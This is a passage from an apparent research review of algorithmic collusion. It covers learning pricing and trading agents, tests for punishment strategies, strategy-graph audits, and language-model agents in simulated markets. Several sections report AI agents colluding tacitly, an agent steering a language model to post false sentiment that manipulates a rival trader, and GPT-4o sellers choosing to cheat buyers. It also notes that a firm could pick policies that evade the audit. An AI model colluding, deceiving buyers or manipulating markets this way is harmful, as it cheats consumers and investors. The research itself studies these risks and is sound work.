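Suppose both agents charge 1.78 in Calvano's market, so each earns 0.323 a round. If one agent cuts its price to 1.62, its profit rises to 0.355 for that round. If both then charge 1.51 in the next round, each earns 0.238. The agent that cut its price gains 0.032 in the first round and loses 0.085 in the second, so the cut is unprofitable even if prices return to 1.78 right after.

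In Calvano and colleagues' sessions, after one agent cut its price, prices typically returned to their old level within five to seven rounds, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. The other agent responded only slightly more harshly to bigger cuts. The agents never learned a "grim trigger", which means charging the competitive price forever after a single cut. An agent that did this would have been stuck in a price war as soon as its partner experimented. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to collude.

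Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute this conclusion. They showed that, in a version of the market with only two prices, non-collusive strategies can produce the same drop and recovery. A one-round price cut is also only one of many ways to cheat, so others might be profitable even if it is not. A researcher can check every alternative policy when there are two prices, but with fifteen prices and 225 possible situations there are 15²²⁵ policies, too many to list.

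Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a larger set of tests on their 1,024 pairs of agents, which they had trained for two million rounds and then frozen. They first reproduced the original result. When they forced one agent to cut its price, the other agent's price fell in 1,013 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both prices returned to their earlier levels or to the same repeating cycle after an average of 4.7 rounds.

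### Does the response look like punishment?

They next forced one agent to *raise* its price to the joint-monopoly level for a round. The other agent cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to about 1.51, though an agent that punishes undercutting should have kept its price or followed the rise. Prices then recovered just as they had after a forced cut.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises set off price wars. They also found that agents may settle on an outcome worse than the competitive one and penalise moves away from it. The price wars could still be punishment, because in theory a scheme can treat any departure from the usual prices, including a rise, as cheating. But human cartels are not known to punish members for charging more, so the comparison with them is weaker.

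Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether the recovery of prices is evidence of punishment. Once both policies are frozen, the two agents' current prices determine their next prices. There are only 225 combinations of prices, so the prices must eventually repeat. The combination or cycle that repeats is called an attractor, and all the combinations that lead to it are its basin. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, every combination led to the same attractor, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance.

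For comparison, the researchers filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random values. Prices still returned exactly to their starting point in 70.4 per cent of trials, compared with 99.2 per cent for the trained agents. The return took 14.1 rounds on average with random tables and 5.1 with trained agents. Training had therefore made the return faster and more reliable, but a return by itself is poor evidence of a deliberate scheme. A recovery that depended on what had happened, such as a return after a cut but not after a rise, would have been evidence of punishment.

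Lopes de Moraes and De Losso give this test too much weight by calling it pivotal. The punishment occurs in the price war, not in the recovery, and a forgiving punishment scheme should also restore high prices from any starting point. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, examined all 101 equilibria of a version of this market with three prices. In all 25 fully collusive equilibria, every combination of prices led to a single attractor. We should therefore expect a single attractor with or without real punishment.

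Another test paired each agent with a scripted rival that follows a grim-trigger strategy. The rival charges a high price until the agent undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. An agent that had learned to respond to threats would have matched the high price. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77 per cent) undercut the rival within four rounds, and cooperation never resumed. The agents also did badly against nine scripted rivals, with an average collusion index of 0.155. Even against a rival that always charged the joint-monopoly price, the index reached only 0.22.

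This shows that the agents cannot recognise a threat from a new rival, but they may still make threats themselves. Because the agents are frozen, they cannot learn what the scripted rival will do, and they may rarely have seen its high starting price late in training. An agent that reliably punished others could therefore still undercut a new rival.

The researchers also compared each agent's responses with the most profitable single-round responses to its rival's last price. If agents had learned to answer low prices with low prices, their actual responses and the most profitable ones should have risen and fallen together. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if they always moved in the same direction, averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. This is moderate evidence against a simple rule of punishing price cuts, though an agent that punished both cuts and rises would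 also have a low correlation.

The agents might have lacked a punishment rule because their tables could not hold one, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand in a table of the same size. The forgiving rule charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold. When a scripted rival undercut it for five rounds, it punished for exactly five rounds and then raised its price again. The other rule is a grim trigger, which keeps punishing once it starts. It has no separate memory of being undercut, but its own last price can serve as a record because it charges the competitive price only after punishment has begun. Both rules worked, so the agents' tables could represent punishment, and the agents' behavior has to be explained by their training.

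### Pairing the agents with strangers

Agents that have learned to enforce high prices should be able to do so with a new partner. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, using frozen Q-learning agents in a version of Calvano's market with 20 prices. They re-paired agents from training runs that differed only in their random numbers. Collusion broke down, and the agents charged roughly competitive prices. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning each policy had adapted so closely to its training partner that it failed with other agents.

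Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the rematching test on a larger scale. The average collusion index was 0.669 when agents played their training partners and 0.134 across 2,000 random pairings. Prices ended below the competitive level in 7.4 per cent of the random pairings.

One objection is that two real punishers could also fall into a price war if each expected a different price. The researchers tested this by matching agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price, and the index still fell to 0.138. This answers most of the objection, but two punishers who agree on the usual price could still disagree about how to end a price war, and so might never return to that price.

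Collusion can survive a change of partner if the agents have less information. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each agent observe only its own last price, some versions of the agents kept their high prices with new partners. The researchers suggest that the agents had to learn simpler patterns, which depended less on a particular rival. Firms could therefore make collusion more durable by agreeing on how to design their software, even if each firm then trained its own. Such an agreement would be human conduct that a regulator could investigate.

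Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that agents can learn schemes of reward and punishment that do not depend on a rival's actions. Even an agent that sees only its own price, and so cannot tell that a rival has undercut it, can learn such a scheme. Courthoud calls the mechanism self-punishment. A regulator who cleared any software that ignored competitors' prices could therefore miss some collusion.

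### Searching for a deviation that pays

The threat of punishment deters an agent from cutting its price only if the cut would be unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the usual calculation for a one-round cut. On average, the cut raised profit by 0.035 in that round and then reduced discounted profit by 0.208. It was unprofitable overall in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92 per cent), which agrees with the original experiment.

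They then looked for the best way to cheat. This is possible without listing every policy, because a frozen partner is just a fixed environment. Let a and b be the last prices of the agent and its partner, and let R(a, b) be the price that the partner's table gives for that situation. The most that the agent can earn from then on, V(a, b), satisfies

V(a, b) = max over p of [ profit(p, R(a, b)) + 0.95 × V(p, R(a, b)) ]

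where p is the agent's next price and 0.95 is the discount factor. Dynamic programming solves this equation for all 225 situations together and gives the exact best response.

On average, the agents' best responses earned 17.5 per cent more than their existing policies, and in the most extreme case 93.7 per cent more. If the agents had deterred each other, their best responses would have earned hardly any more. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing an exact best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

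The agents that charge 1.78 can illustrate how a longer plan succeeds where a one-round cut fails. The partner answers a cut to 1.62 by charging 1.51, and under its old policy the cutter would also charge 1.51. Suppose the cutter stays at 1.62 instead, and the partner's table lists 1.93 as its next price in that situation. The cutter earns only 0.224 while it waits, but it can then charge 1.66 against the partner's 1.93 and earn about 0.41. If the table lists 1.93 again after that round, the cutter can repeat this indefinitely. The impulse-response test would miss this plan because it returns the cutter to its old policy after one round.

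Tables can contain such odd entries because the agents explore less and less during training. They eventually visit only a few prices near the ones they usually charge, so the values for other prices are based on little experience. On this account, prices stay high because neither agent tries the plans that would be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may still discourage a simple price cut.

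Their result seems to conflict with one from the original experiment. Calvano and colleagues reported that both agents were playing a best response in about half of the sessions, at least at the prices they reached, and that the average agent gave up only 0.2 per cent of its profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read this figure as the gain from changing one price and then following the old policy. If they are right, both results can be correct. However, Calvano and colleagues say they compared each agent with the optimal strategy against its rival, and they concluded that a rival could gain very little by exploiting a trained agent. Running both calculations on the same set of policies would resolve the disagreement.

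Differences in training explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after a fixed number of rounds and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 rounds. When they trained five more pairs until their policies were stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain from a best response fell to 10.4 per cent. In all five pairs, a one-round price cut still failed to increase profit. Five pairs are too few to estimate how much more the gain would shrink in general.

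It is also unclear how strict the standard should be. Finding the best response requires complete knowledge of the partner's table, which no competitor would have. A threat that deters only the obvious ways to cheat may be enough to keep prices high in practice, and human cartels are not held to the standard of withstanding a perfectly informed cheater.

The last experiment divided the same range of prices more finely while keeping training at two million rounds. The average collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. The index should have fallen less if the agents had a general rule for punishing lower prices, but Q-learning can hardly learn such a rule because it stores a separate value for every price. With 200 prices, each table has eight million entries, and two million rounds can update at most a quarter of them. Too little training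 would weaken punishment as much as any other form of coordination, so the experiment is weak evidence about which one the agents used.

### The case that the collusion is genuine

In a later paper, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso discuss, Calvano and colleagues distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. Collusion is spurious when prices are high because the agents have not learned that a price cut would be profitable. The researchers include here the high prices that arise when agents start with inflated values and never explore at random. They classify the collusion in their 2020 experiment as genuine because the agents respond to price cuts and prices depend on how much weight the agents give to future profits.

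The dependence of collusion on how much agents value future profits is the better of the two arguments, since retaliation does little to deter an impatient agent. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of agents, the average collusion index rose from 0.20 with a discount factor of 0.1 to 0.65 with a factor of 0.95. This evidence is not conclusive because, as Calvano and colleagues acknowledge, changing the discount factor also changes how quickly new experience displaces old estimates.

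Agents in simpler markets have learned punishment that is easier to recognise. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) uses a stylised market where researchers can interpret the learned strategies, and reports that Q-learning agents learned to punish deviations. The most successful ones learned "win-stay, lose-shift", a well-known strategy that repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. These results are compatible with those of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who limit their claims to Calvano's market with its standard settings.

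The strongest practical argument for taking the problem seriously is that Calvano's re-paired agents lost most of their extra profit but regained much of it as they continued to learn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso estimate that this takes tens of thousands of rounds. If agents set one price a minute, 10,000 rounds take about a week, but Eschenbaum and colleagues consider relearning on this scale unlikely to be feasible in a real market.

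The recovery shows that a regulator could not keep prices down for long by separating a pair of fast-learning agents once. The agents have to rebuild the arrangement with each new partner, so the recovery is not evidence that they carry a punishment strategy from one to the next. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) study a case between frozen and fully learning agents. Their agents start with pretrained policies, which may be competitive, naively cooperative or robustly collusive, and then choose how to adapt during a limited period of play. This is closer to what firms would face, because each would choose its software without knowing what its competitor had chosen.

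### Reading a pair of policies as a graph

A regulator who could query a firm's frozen software might be able to look for punishment directly. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose drawing the two agents' policies as a strategy graph. Each point, called a state, is a possible combination of last round's prices, and an arrow leads from it to the combination the agents would charge next.

With two sellers and two prices, there are only four states. The table shows where each leads under three pairs of policies:

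| Prices last round | Both punish | Both always charge low | Both always charge high |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High, high | Low, low | High, high |
| High, low | Low, low | Low, low | High, high |
| Low, high | Low, low | Low, low | High, high |
| Low, low | High, high | Low, low | High, high |

The sellers that punish use win-stay, lose-shift: they charge the high price if both sellers' last prices were the same and the low price if they differed. If the low and high prices are the competitive and joint-monopoly prices in Calvano's market, a seller that undercuts once earns 0.368 instead of 0.337 in that round, then only 0.223 in the next, when both charge the low price. A seller that undercuts in every round earns an average of 0.295. Either way, it earns less than by keeping the high price, so the high prices are stable.

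The graph of the punishing pair has a distinctive shape. After either seller cuts its price, the path back to high prices runs through "low, low". Eschenbaum and Meylahn use two main measures to detect this:

- Maximum betweenness is the largest number of states whose path to the attractor includes the same intermediate state, counting that state itself. It is 3 for the punishing pair, because three states go through "low, low", and 1 for the other two pairs.
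- Attractor in-degree is the number of arrows that lead directly into the attractor, including its own. It is 2 for the punishing pair and 4 for the others. If the attractor is a cycle, the measure is an average over its states.

Neither measure uses the prices themselves, so a regulator would not need to know the firms' costs, estimate demand or work out the competitive price. But sellers who always charge the high price have exactly the same graph as sellers who always charge the low one. The measures detect punishment, so they would miss overcharging that happens without it.

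In the market with three prices, which has nine states, maximum betweenness was 1 in every competitive equilibrium and between 5 and 8 in every fully collusive one. Across the researchers' 1,800 pairs of trained agents, the correlation with the collusion index was 0.67 for maximum betweenness and −0.67 for attractor in-degree. Both relationships held when the researchers combined 500 trained pairs with 500 rematched ones, whose average index was only 0.14.

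Eschenbaum and Meylahn call this pattern a signature of reward and punishment, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no punishment scheme in agents trained by nearly the same method. The correlations don't show which is right, because they connect the shape of the graph with high profits, not with retaliation, and a bottleneck in the graph need not be a price war. Among the patient agents with an index above 0.8, practically every path in the median pair went through one state. Looking up the prices at that state would show whether it was a punishment or just the last step on the way back.

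The measures also miss grim triggers, in which both sellers charge the high price only if both did so last time. "High, high" then leads to itself and the other three states lead to "low, low", so the graph has two separate parts. The audit examines only the larger part, which looks competitive. The researchers classed 28 equilibria as competitive, and 27 of them have this form. They report that learned policies rarely take it, but a firm that knew about the audit could choose it deliberately.

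Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose using the graph to decide which firms to investigate, not to prove collusion, and they give no cutoff for a suspicious score. The regulator would have to verify that the software it queried was the software the firm used. The number of states also grows very quickly. There are more than 2.5 billion when four sellers choose from fifteen prices and remember two rounds instead of one.

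### Agents too large to solve exactly

The policies of neural-network agents that choose from continuous prices can't be listed in a table and solved for a best response. A researcher can still estimate a best response by freezing all the agents except one and retraining that one to exploit the others. If the retrained agent earns much more than before, the original policies were not in equilibrium.

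Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, used this method in a simulated electricity market with ten generating companies. A day has 96 periods. In each period, every company offers its electricity in ten blocks at rising prices, and the market operator accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand, subject to the limits of the network. After training all ten agents together, the researchers tested each one as follows:

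1. They froze the other nine agents and switched off their exploration.
2. They retrained the remaining agent with the same learning method, so that it could adapt to nine fixed opponents.
3. They compared its new profit with its old one on the same demand data.

The largest gain was 1.27 per cent, for an agent whose daily profit rose from about $201,200 to $203,800. The average gain across all ten agents was about 0.20 per cent. Xu and colleagues conclude that the agents were close to an equilibrium.

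The true gains could be considerably larger. Six of the ten retrained agents earned less than before, one of them by 2.7 per cent, and the researchers recorded their gains as zero. A best response can never earn less than the policy it replaces, so in these six cases retraining failed to find a policy even as good as the original. Its errors were evidently as large as the gains it was supposed to measure. In a simpler market where Xu and colleagues could calculate the best possible profit, the same learning method ended 3 to 4 per cent below it.

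Retraining therefore gives a lower bound on what an agent could gain. A large gain proves that the original policies were not best responses, but a small gain may only mean that the search was poor. Researchers could measure how much the method misses by trying it on Q-learning pairs, where dynamic programming gives the largest possible gain exactly.

Even a gain of exactly zero would not show that prices were competitive. No seller in a competitive equilibrium can gain by changing only its own strategy, but the same is true of the two sellers in the four-state example, who charge the joint-monopoly price and punish any cut. Xu and colleagues did not need to distinguish these cases because they wanted to know whether their simulation had reached an equilibrium. A researcher looking for collusion would also have to compare the prices with a competitive benchmark and test how the agents respond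 when one of them cuts its price.

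## Speculators that coordinate without communicating

Unlike shops, which can see their rivals' prices, traders in a financial market usually can't see who placed an order. They see only how the price moved, and other people's orders move it too. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning agents would still avoid competing with each other.

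### Why informed traders gain by holding back

The simulated market has four kinds of participant. Informed speculators know exactly what an asset is worth. Noise traders place random orders, for instance because they need cash. Information-insensitive investors ignore news, buying when the price is below the asset's average value and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and noise traders and sets a price that limits both its own inventory and its pricing errors. The asset then pays out its true value and expires, and the next round begins with a new one.

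Suppose such assets are worth 100 on average, but two speculators know that this one is worth 112. Each share bought raises the price by 1, and everyone trades at the final price:

| A buys | B buys | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 106 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 107 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 108 | 16 | 16 |

If both buy four shares, neither can earn more by changing its order alone, so this is the competitive outcome. In a cartel, each would buy three. Both speculators would profit from the wider gap that smaller orders leave between the price and the true value, but each could earn more by buying a fourth share while the other still bought three.

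Dou and colleagues scored profits from 0 (competitive) to 1 (cartel), like the profit gain in Calvano's market. With two speculators, a cartel earns only an eighth more than competitors (18 instead of 16), so even a high score means a modest increase in profit.

### How much the agents earned

The researchers replaced the speculators with two Q-learning agents. Each agent saw the current asset's true value and the previous asset's price and true value. Its reward was its trading profit. It chose from fifteen order sizes, from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended each session once the agents' policies had stayed the same for a million rounds. Sessions lasted between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

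They measured noise as the standard deviation of the noise traders' order. With noise of 0.1, the average score was about 0.75, and the agents earned about 10 per cent more than the competitive profit. As noise increased, the score fell and then rose. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein says there was no collusion at intermediate noise levels, but the original paper reports profits above the competitive level at every noise level.

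The range of permitted orders could account for much of the score. In the example above, the range would be 2.9 to 4.1 shares. Two agents that picked orders from it at random would buy 3.5 shares each on average and score about 0.68. A score of 0.75 by itself is therefore weak evidence of coordination, and the agents' behaviour is more informative.

### Price triggers when noise is low

In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described how firms could sustain collusion without observing each other's actions. Each firm cooperates until the market price crosses a threshold and then competes for a while.

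Suppose the asset in the example is worth 112 in every round. Each speculator buys three shares as long as the last price was no higher than 106, but after a higher price it buys four shares for two rounds. A speculator that cheats by buying a fourth share raises the price to 107. It gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in each of the next two, so cheating is unprofitable unless it cares little about the future. But the price also reaches 107 if noise traders happen to buy one share. If this happens often, the speculators frequently punish each other when none has cheated, and the threat of punishment deters cheating less. Dou and colleagues proved that price triggers cannot sustain collusion when noise is high enough.

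Q-learning agents do not reason about threats, so they must reach such a strategy by trial and error. According to Dou and colleagues, large orders appear most profitable early in training, while the rival is still trading at random. Once both agents place them regularly, profits fall, and so do the values the agents have stored for those orders. Through exploration, the agents then learn that smaller orders earn more after a round in which the price moved only moderately. Both begin to place small orders after such rounds, which keeps price movements moderate. After a large movement, the agents still find large orders more profitable, and placing them acts as the punishment.

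The researchers tested the trained agents in several ways:

- They forced one agent to place a larger order for a round. Its profit rose and its rival's fell. In the next round, both agents traded aggressively and both earned less than usual.
- They added an unexpected order from the noise traders. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of an average speculator's order produced no response on average. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all produced a similar burst of aggressive trading, as a threshold would predict.
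- They retrained the agents without showing them the last price. The profit score fell to zero.

The retraining result is the most convincing because random orders would have scored about 0.68. The agents without the last price must therefore have learned to compete, so the high profits depended on remembering that price.

The lack of response to the smallest order is less informative because the agents would usually have seen no change in price. They see prices rounded to a list of 31 values, and under the paper's settings that order moves the price by only about a tenth of the gap between neighboring values. The paper also shows that the responses closely resemble those of a theoretical price-trigger strategy, but the researchers chose the length and probability of the theoretical punishment to match the simulation.

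Some of the doubts about punishment among pricing agents apply here too. Forcing an agent to place a smaller order would show whether its rival punishes only aggressive trading or reacts to any unusual price. The researchers report that no local change of strategy was profitable, but a search for the best response could find a more complex change that is profitable.

The noise was also very low. A typical speculator's order is roughly 110 shares by the model's formulas, so noise of 0.1 is less than a thousandth of one order. Price triggers were the main mechanism only up to noise of about 2.7, or 2.5 per cent of an order. Traders in a busy market would seldom see their rivals' actions so clearly.

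### A learning bias when noise is high

When the researchers raised the noise to 100 and again forced one agent to place a larger order, its rival did not react, and the agent then returned to its usual order. Profits were still well above the competitive level, so something other than punishment must have kept the orders small.

Dou and colleagues attribute the small orders to a bias in how the agents learn from chance outcomes. In the example, suppose noise traders are equally likely to buy ten shares or sell ten, while the other speculator buys three. Buying four shares then earns −20 or 60, an average of 20, while buying three earns −12 or 48, an average of 18.

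Suppose an agent has stored these averages correctly, considers only immediate profit and has a learning rate of 0.1. It buys four shares and has an unlucky round, so the stored value of buying four falls from 20 to 16. The agent switches to buying three, and the stored value stays too low because the agent no longer buys four. If the round had been lucky, the value would have risen to 24, the agent would have kept buying four, and later results would have corrected the error. Small orders can be unlucky too, but their profits vary less, so the agent is less likely to abandon them by mistake.

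The researchers call this "over-pruning" because the agent discards aggressive strategies too early. Similarly, the stored values of untested prices never recovered in Asker and colleagues' market, but in over-pruning the errors come from random shocks.

Two other results help to distinguish the mechanisms. First, raising the discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95 increased profits at low noise, as expected if the agents are avoiding future punishment, but had little effect at high noise. Second, increasing noise reduced profits at the low end of the noise range, where it obscures the rival's behaviour, but raised them at the high end, where it strengthens the bias.

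None of this measures the bias directly. One could measure it by comparing the agents' stored values for large orders with what those orders earn on average in repeated trials.

The researchers also tried a market with one-hundredth as many information-insensitive investors, and found the learning bias at both low and high noise. They attribute this to the market maker concentrating on estimating the asset's true value, which forces speculators to trade cautiously and makes prices less informative. But their formula gives that estimate a weight of only 0.4 per cent in the price. A simpler explanation is that each share moves the price about 100 times as far, so the speculators trade about a hundredth as much. Noise of 0.1 is then no longer low, because it is about 9 per cent of a typical order.

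### Is a shared mistake collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling either mechanism "collusion", because the word means a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues deny that there was one. They instead use an economic definition, under which traders collude if they earn more than the competitive profit and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Dou and colleagues accept that the learning bias may not qualify as collusion under the stricter standard of Calvano and colleagues.

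The objection is stronger for the bias than for price triggers. An agent that wrongly avoids large orders gives up profit, and its rival benefits from the mistake. Price triggers belong at the top of the first section's scale of discovery, but the bias may not even require two learning agents, since an agent trained alone against rivals with fixed rules might also learn to avoid large orders.

A regulator could disrupt price triggers by limiting what agents remember, but Dou and colleagues warn that such limits could worsen the learning bias.

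### What it costs everyone else

Under both mechanisms, when the agents earned higher profits, prices were less informative, liquidity was lower and pricing errors were larger. The researchers measure price informativeness as the variance of the speculators' combined order divided by the variance of the noise traders' order. In the example, a cartel buys six shares instead of eight, which reduces this measure by 44 per cent. At a score of 0.75, each speculator buys 3.5 shares, informativeness is 23 per cent below the competitive level, and the price ends 5 below the true value instead of 4.

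They measure liquidity by how little the market maker's inventory changes when noise traders place a larger order. Collusion barely affects this measure in the main market, because the information-insensitive investors absorb nearly all of the order. By the paper's formulas, each extra share that noise traders order changes the market maker's inventory by less than a millionth of a share, with or without collusion.

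In the low-noise market, each agent earned about 54 a round, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. Most of this loss would have occurred without collusion, since two competing speculators would have taken about 98 from them. When noise was 100, the agents again earned about 54 each, but 88 of their combined profit came from the information-insensitive investors and 20 from the noise traders.

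Collusion generally weakened with more speculators. As their number rose from two to nine, profits fell towards the competitive level, although at low noise the decline began only with four speculators.

### Agents that plan a bubble

The agents in these experiments react to the last round. In a second paper with Goldstein and Ji, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the agents also have a planning module that predicts how today's trades will affect later prices. The market now contains trend followers and arbitrageurs, who have limited capacity to trade against pricing errors.

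In a typical result described by Goldstein, the speculators buy together after an asset's fundamental value rises, pushing the price well above the new value. They then sell together, and the price falls back to the fundamental value. Their profit comes from the trend followers. Mizuta's genetic algorithm found a similar pump-and-dump for a single trader, whereas these speculators have to coordinate their timing.

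This is harder than ordinary collusion for two reasons. First, once the price is far too high, each speculator would do better to sell before the others, so a plan that suited everyone at the start no longer does. Second, if one speculator does not join the early buying, a large bubble may never form, and the others then have little means of punishing that speculator.

The paper reports that when trend following was strong, agents with planning modules overcame both problems by using a more complex version of price triggers. The simpler Q-learning agents did not produce the same price path. As in the first paper, the agents could not communicate.

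Running the same market with a single planning agent would be useful. If that agent produced a similar bubble, much of the behaviour would be due to the trend followers rather than to coordination.

### Similar results in other trading games

Agents can also hold back when they have no private information. An earlier paper, *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), studied two deep Q-learning agents that had to sell the same asset. Such agents use neural networks in place of tables. Each seller wants to trade before the other's orders push the price down, but selling faster raises its trading costs. The agents' strategies departed from the competitive equilibrium, which the researchers interpret as tacit collusion.

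Two papers from 2026 continue the research on this game. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* links the higher profits to the agents' memory, which is consistent with what happened when Dou and colleagues removed the last price. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* studies the collusive behaviour itself rather than the profits.

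Market makers may also coordinate without communicating. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes work by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers trained by deep reinforcement learning settled on spreads above the competitive level.

These studies support the general finding that learning traders can earn more than they should under competition, but they use different markets and do not replicate the two mechanisms. Learning is also imperfect in more realistic markets. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) calibrated a simulated market to realistic price impact and predictability. Its deep learning traders behaved broadly like fully informed rational traders but fell short of them quantitatively.

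### Would the agents do this in a real market?

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms largely avoid a familiar problem with experiments on people, who may behave differently in a laboratory than at work. Algorithms, he says, "do not know the difference between the two". He concludes that the results are quite credible as evidence about real markets. In his slides (2026) for the same talk, Goldstein more cautiously claims only that algorithms are "less subject to external validity concerns".

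He is right that a Q-learning agent doesn't try to please the experimenter. Given the same table and observations, it will choose the same order in a simulation and on an exchange. But external validity also depends on whether the agent would learn the same table and see the same observations in a real market, which requires the simulated market, rivals and training to be realistic.

The simulated speculators all know the asset's exact value, and they learn after every round what the price should have been. The distributions of asset values and noise never change. In workshop comments on the first paper, Yang (2025) pointed out that real market conditions probably vary widely between episodes, and asked whether traders would have enough observations to train such an algorithm.

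Training time is a serious obstacle. Even if a new asset expired every second, 20 million rounds would take almost eight months and 50 billion about 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues agree that training in live markets is impractical, but say that hedge funds often train their software in simulated markets. The agents' behaviour would then depend on each firm's simulator, including the rivals the firm put in it.

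Two agents trained by different firms might therefore fail to coordinate, as re-paired pricing agents did, especially if they had learned different price thresholds. The learning bias should persist more easily after a change of partner, because it does not depend on how a rival responds. It could also affect many firms at once. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may share their errors, which a market absorbs less easily than independent ones.

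Dou and colleagues call their first paper a proof of concept and say that future work should use trading environments estimated from data. Goldstein's argument would be much stronger for an experiment that used the software that firms deploy, trained as they train it, in a market that reproduced real order data.

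## Language-model agents in simulated markets

A large language model can explain what a price war is and how a cartel works before it sets its first price, whereas the agents in the earlier sections knew nothing about markets when their training began. The model's developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, including some about markets, and then train it further to give answers that people find useful.

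Most experiments put a language model into a market without training it there. The model adapts only by reading a record of earlier rounds and its own notes. This makes the first section's scale of discovery harder to apply, because a language model that fakes demand may be repeating a tactic from its training data, whereas a Q-learning agent must have learned to do so in the simulation. The language model's behaviour alone does not show whether it discovered the tactic or repeated it.

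Models can also have ethical constraints before they enter a simulated market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, asked several models to set prices for a monopoly. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once citing the risk of manipulating prices, though it had no competitor to collude with.

### A trader that chooses the mood of its posts

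Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, combined a reinforcement learning agent that made the decisions with a small language model, Llama 3.2, that wrote social media posts for it.

The simulation replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight shares and one fund. The agent used a refinement of deep deterministic policy gradient, the method behind the learning benchmark manipulator. Its inputs were its own holdings and open orders and the recent state of the order book. About every 30 seconds it produced two numbers, one for how many shares to buy or sell and a score between −1 and 1 for the mood of its next post. The program turned this score into words such as "extremely negative" and passed them to the language model with a list of recent orders. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action.

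One other trader, the sentiment trader, read the posts. About once a minute, it took a random sample from a feed that also contained posts Byrd had generated from the real orders. A separate model labelled each post as positive, neutral or negative and gave a confidence score. The trader added up the scores for each label and used the label with the highest total as its price forecast, and it did not learn to rely less on the feed.

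The agent made an average of $533 per security per day when it could not post and $803 when it could, a rise of about 50 per cent. Byrd concludes that the agent had learned to steer the sentiment trader.

The evidence for this is weaker than the percentage suggests. The sentiment trader's average loss rose by only about $2, from $17.30 to $19.75, while the agent gained $270 more. The sentiment trader's orders could have moved the price and let the agent profit from the replayed orders, but the averages do not show that this happened. The agent's results also often varied by $2,000 or more from one trial to the next. If the trials were independent, the $270 increase would have a standard error of about $200, so chance could explain it. Comparing the same days with and without posts might give a clearer answer.

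Byrd also evaluated each agent on the hour of data it had trained on. In earlier tests without the sentiment trader, agents made an average of $518 on their training hour and $20 on a later half-hour. Much of what they learned therefore applied only to the training hour. A useful control would replace the agent's chosen mood with a random one, to test whether the extra profit depended on what the posts said.

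If the agent did learn to manipulate the market, it did so without any information that its second number controlled a post. It had a reason to mislead, but the falsehoods came from the language model, which had no stake in the profits. In one post, the language model falsely reported that someone had just sold 10,000 shares and accused other traders of a pump-and-dump. An investigator who read everything the language model wrote would not find out why the agent's second number called for a negative post at that moment.

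### Sellers that can lie about quality

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o makes the decisions for all ten sellers and ten buyers in an online marketplace that lasts ten rounds. A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to its buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. Buyers see only the advertised quality until they have paid, and then they rate the seller up or down. A seller that passes off a low-quality product as high-quality earns $6 instead of $4, and the buyer loses $4.

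The researchers interviewed every seller in every round and kept the interviews out of the sellers' memory. Each question described one weakness of reputation systems and offered two answers:

| Weakness | How a seller could exploit it | Sellers choosing to exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Cheat in the final round, when ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Re-entry | Discard bad reviews by starting again under a new identity | 63% |
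| Initial window | Sell poor products before buyers have any ratings to go by | 43% |
| Value imbalance | Build a reputation on cheap sales, then exploit it on expensive ones | 23% |
| Reputation lag | Cheat while the bad ratings are not yet visible | 16% |

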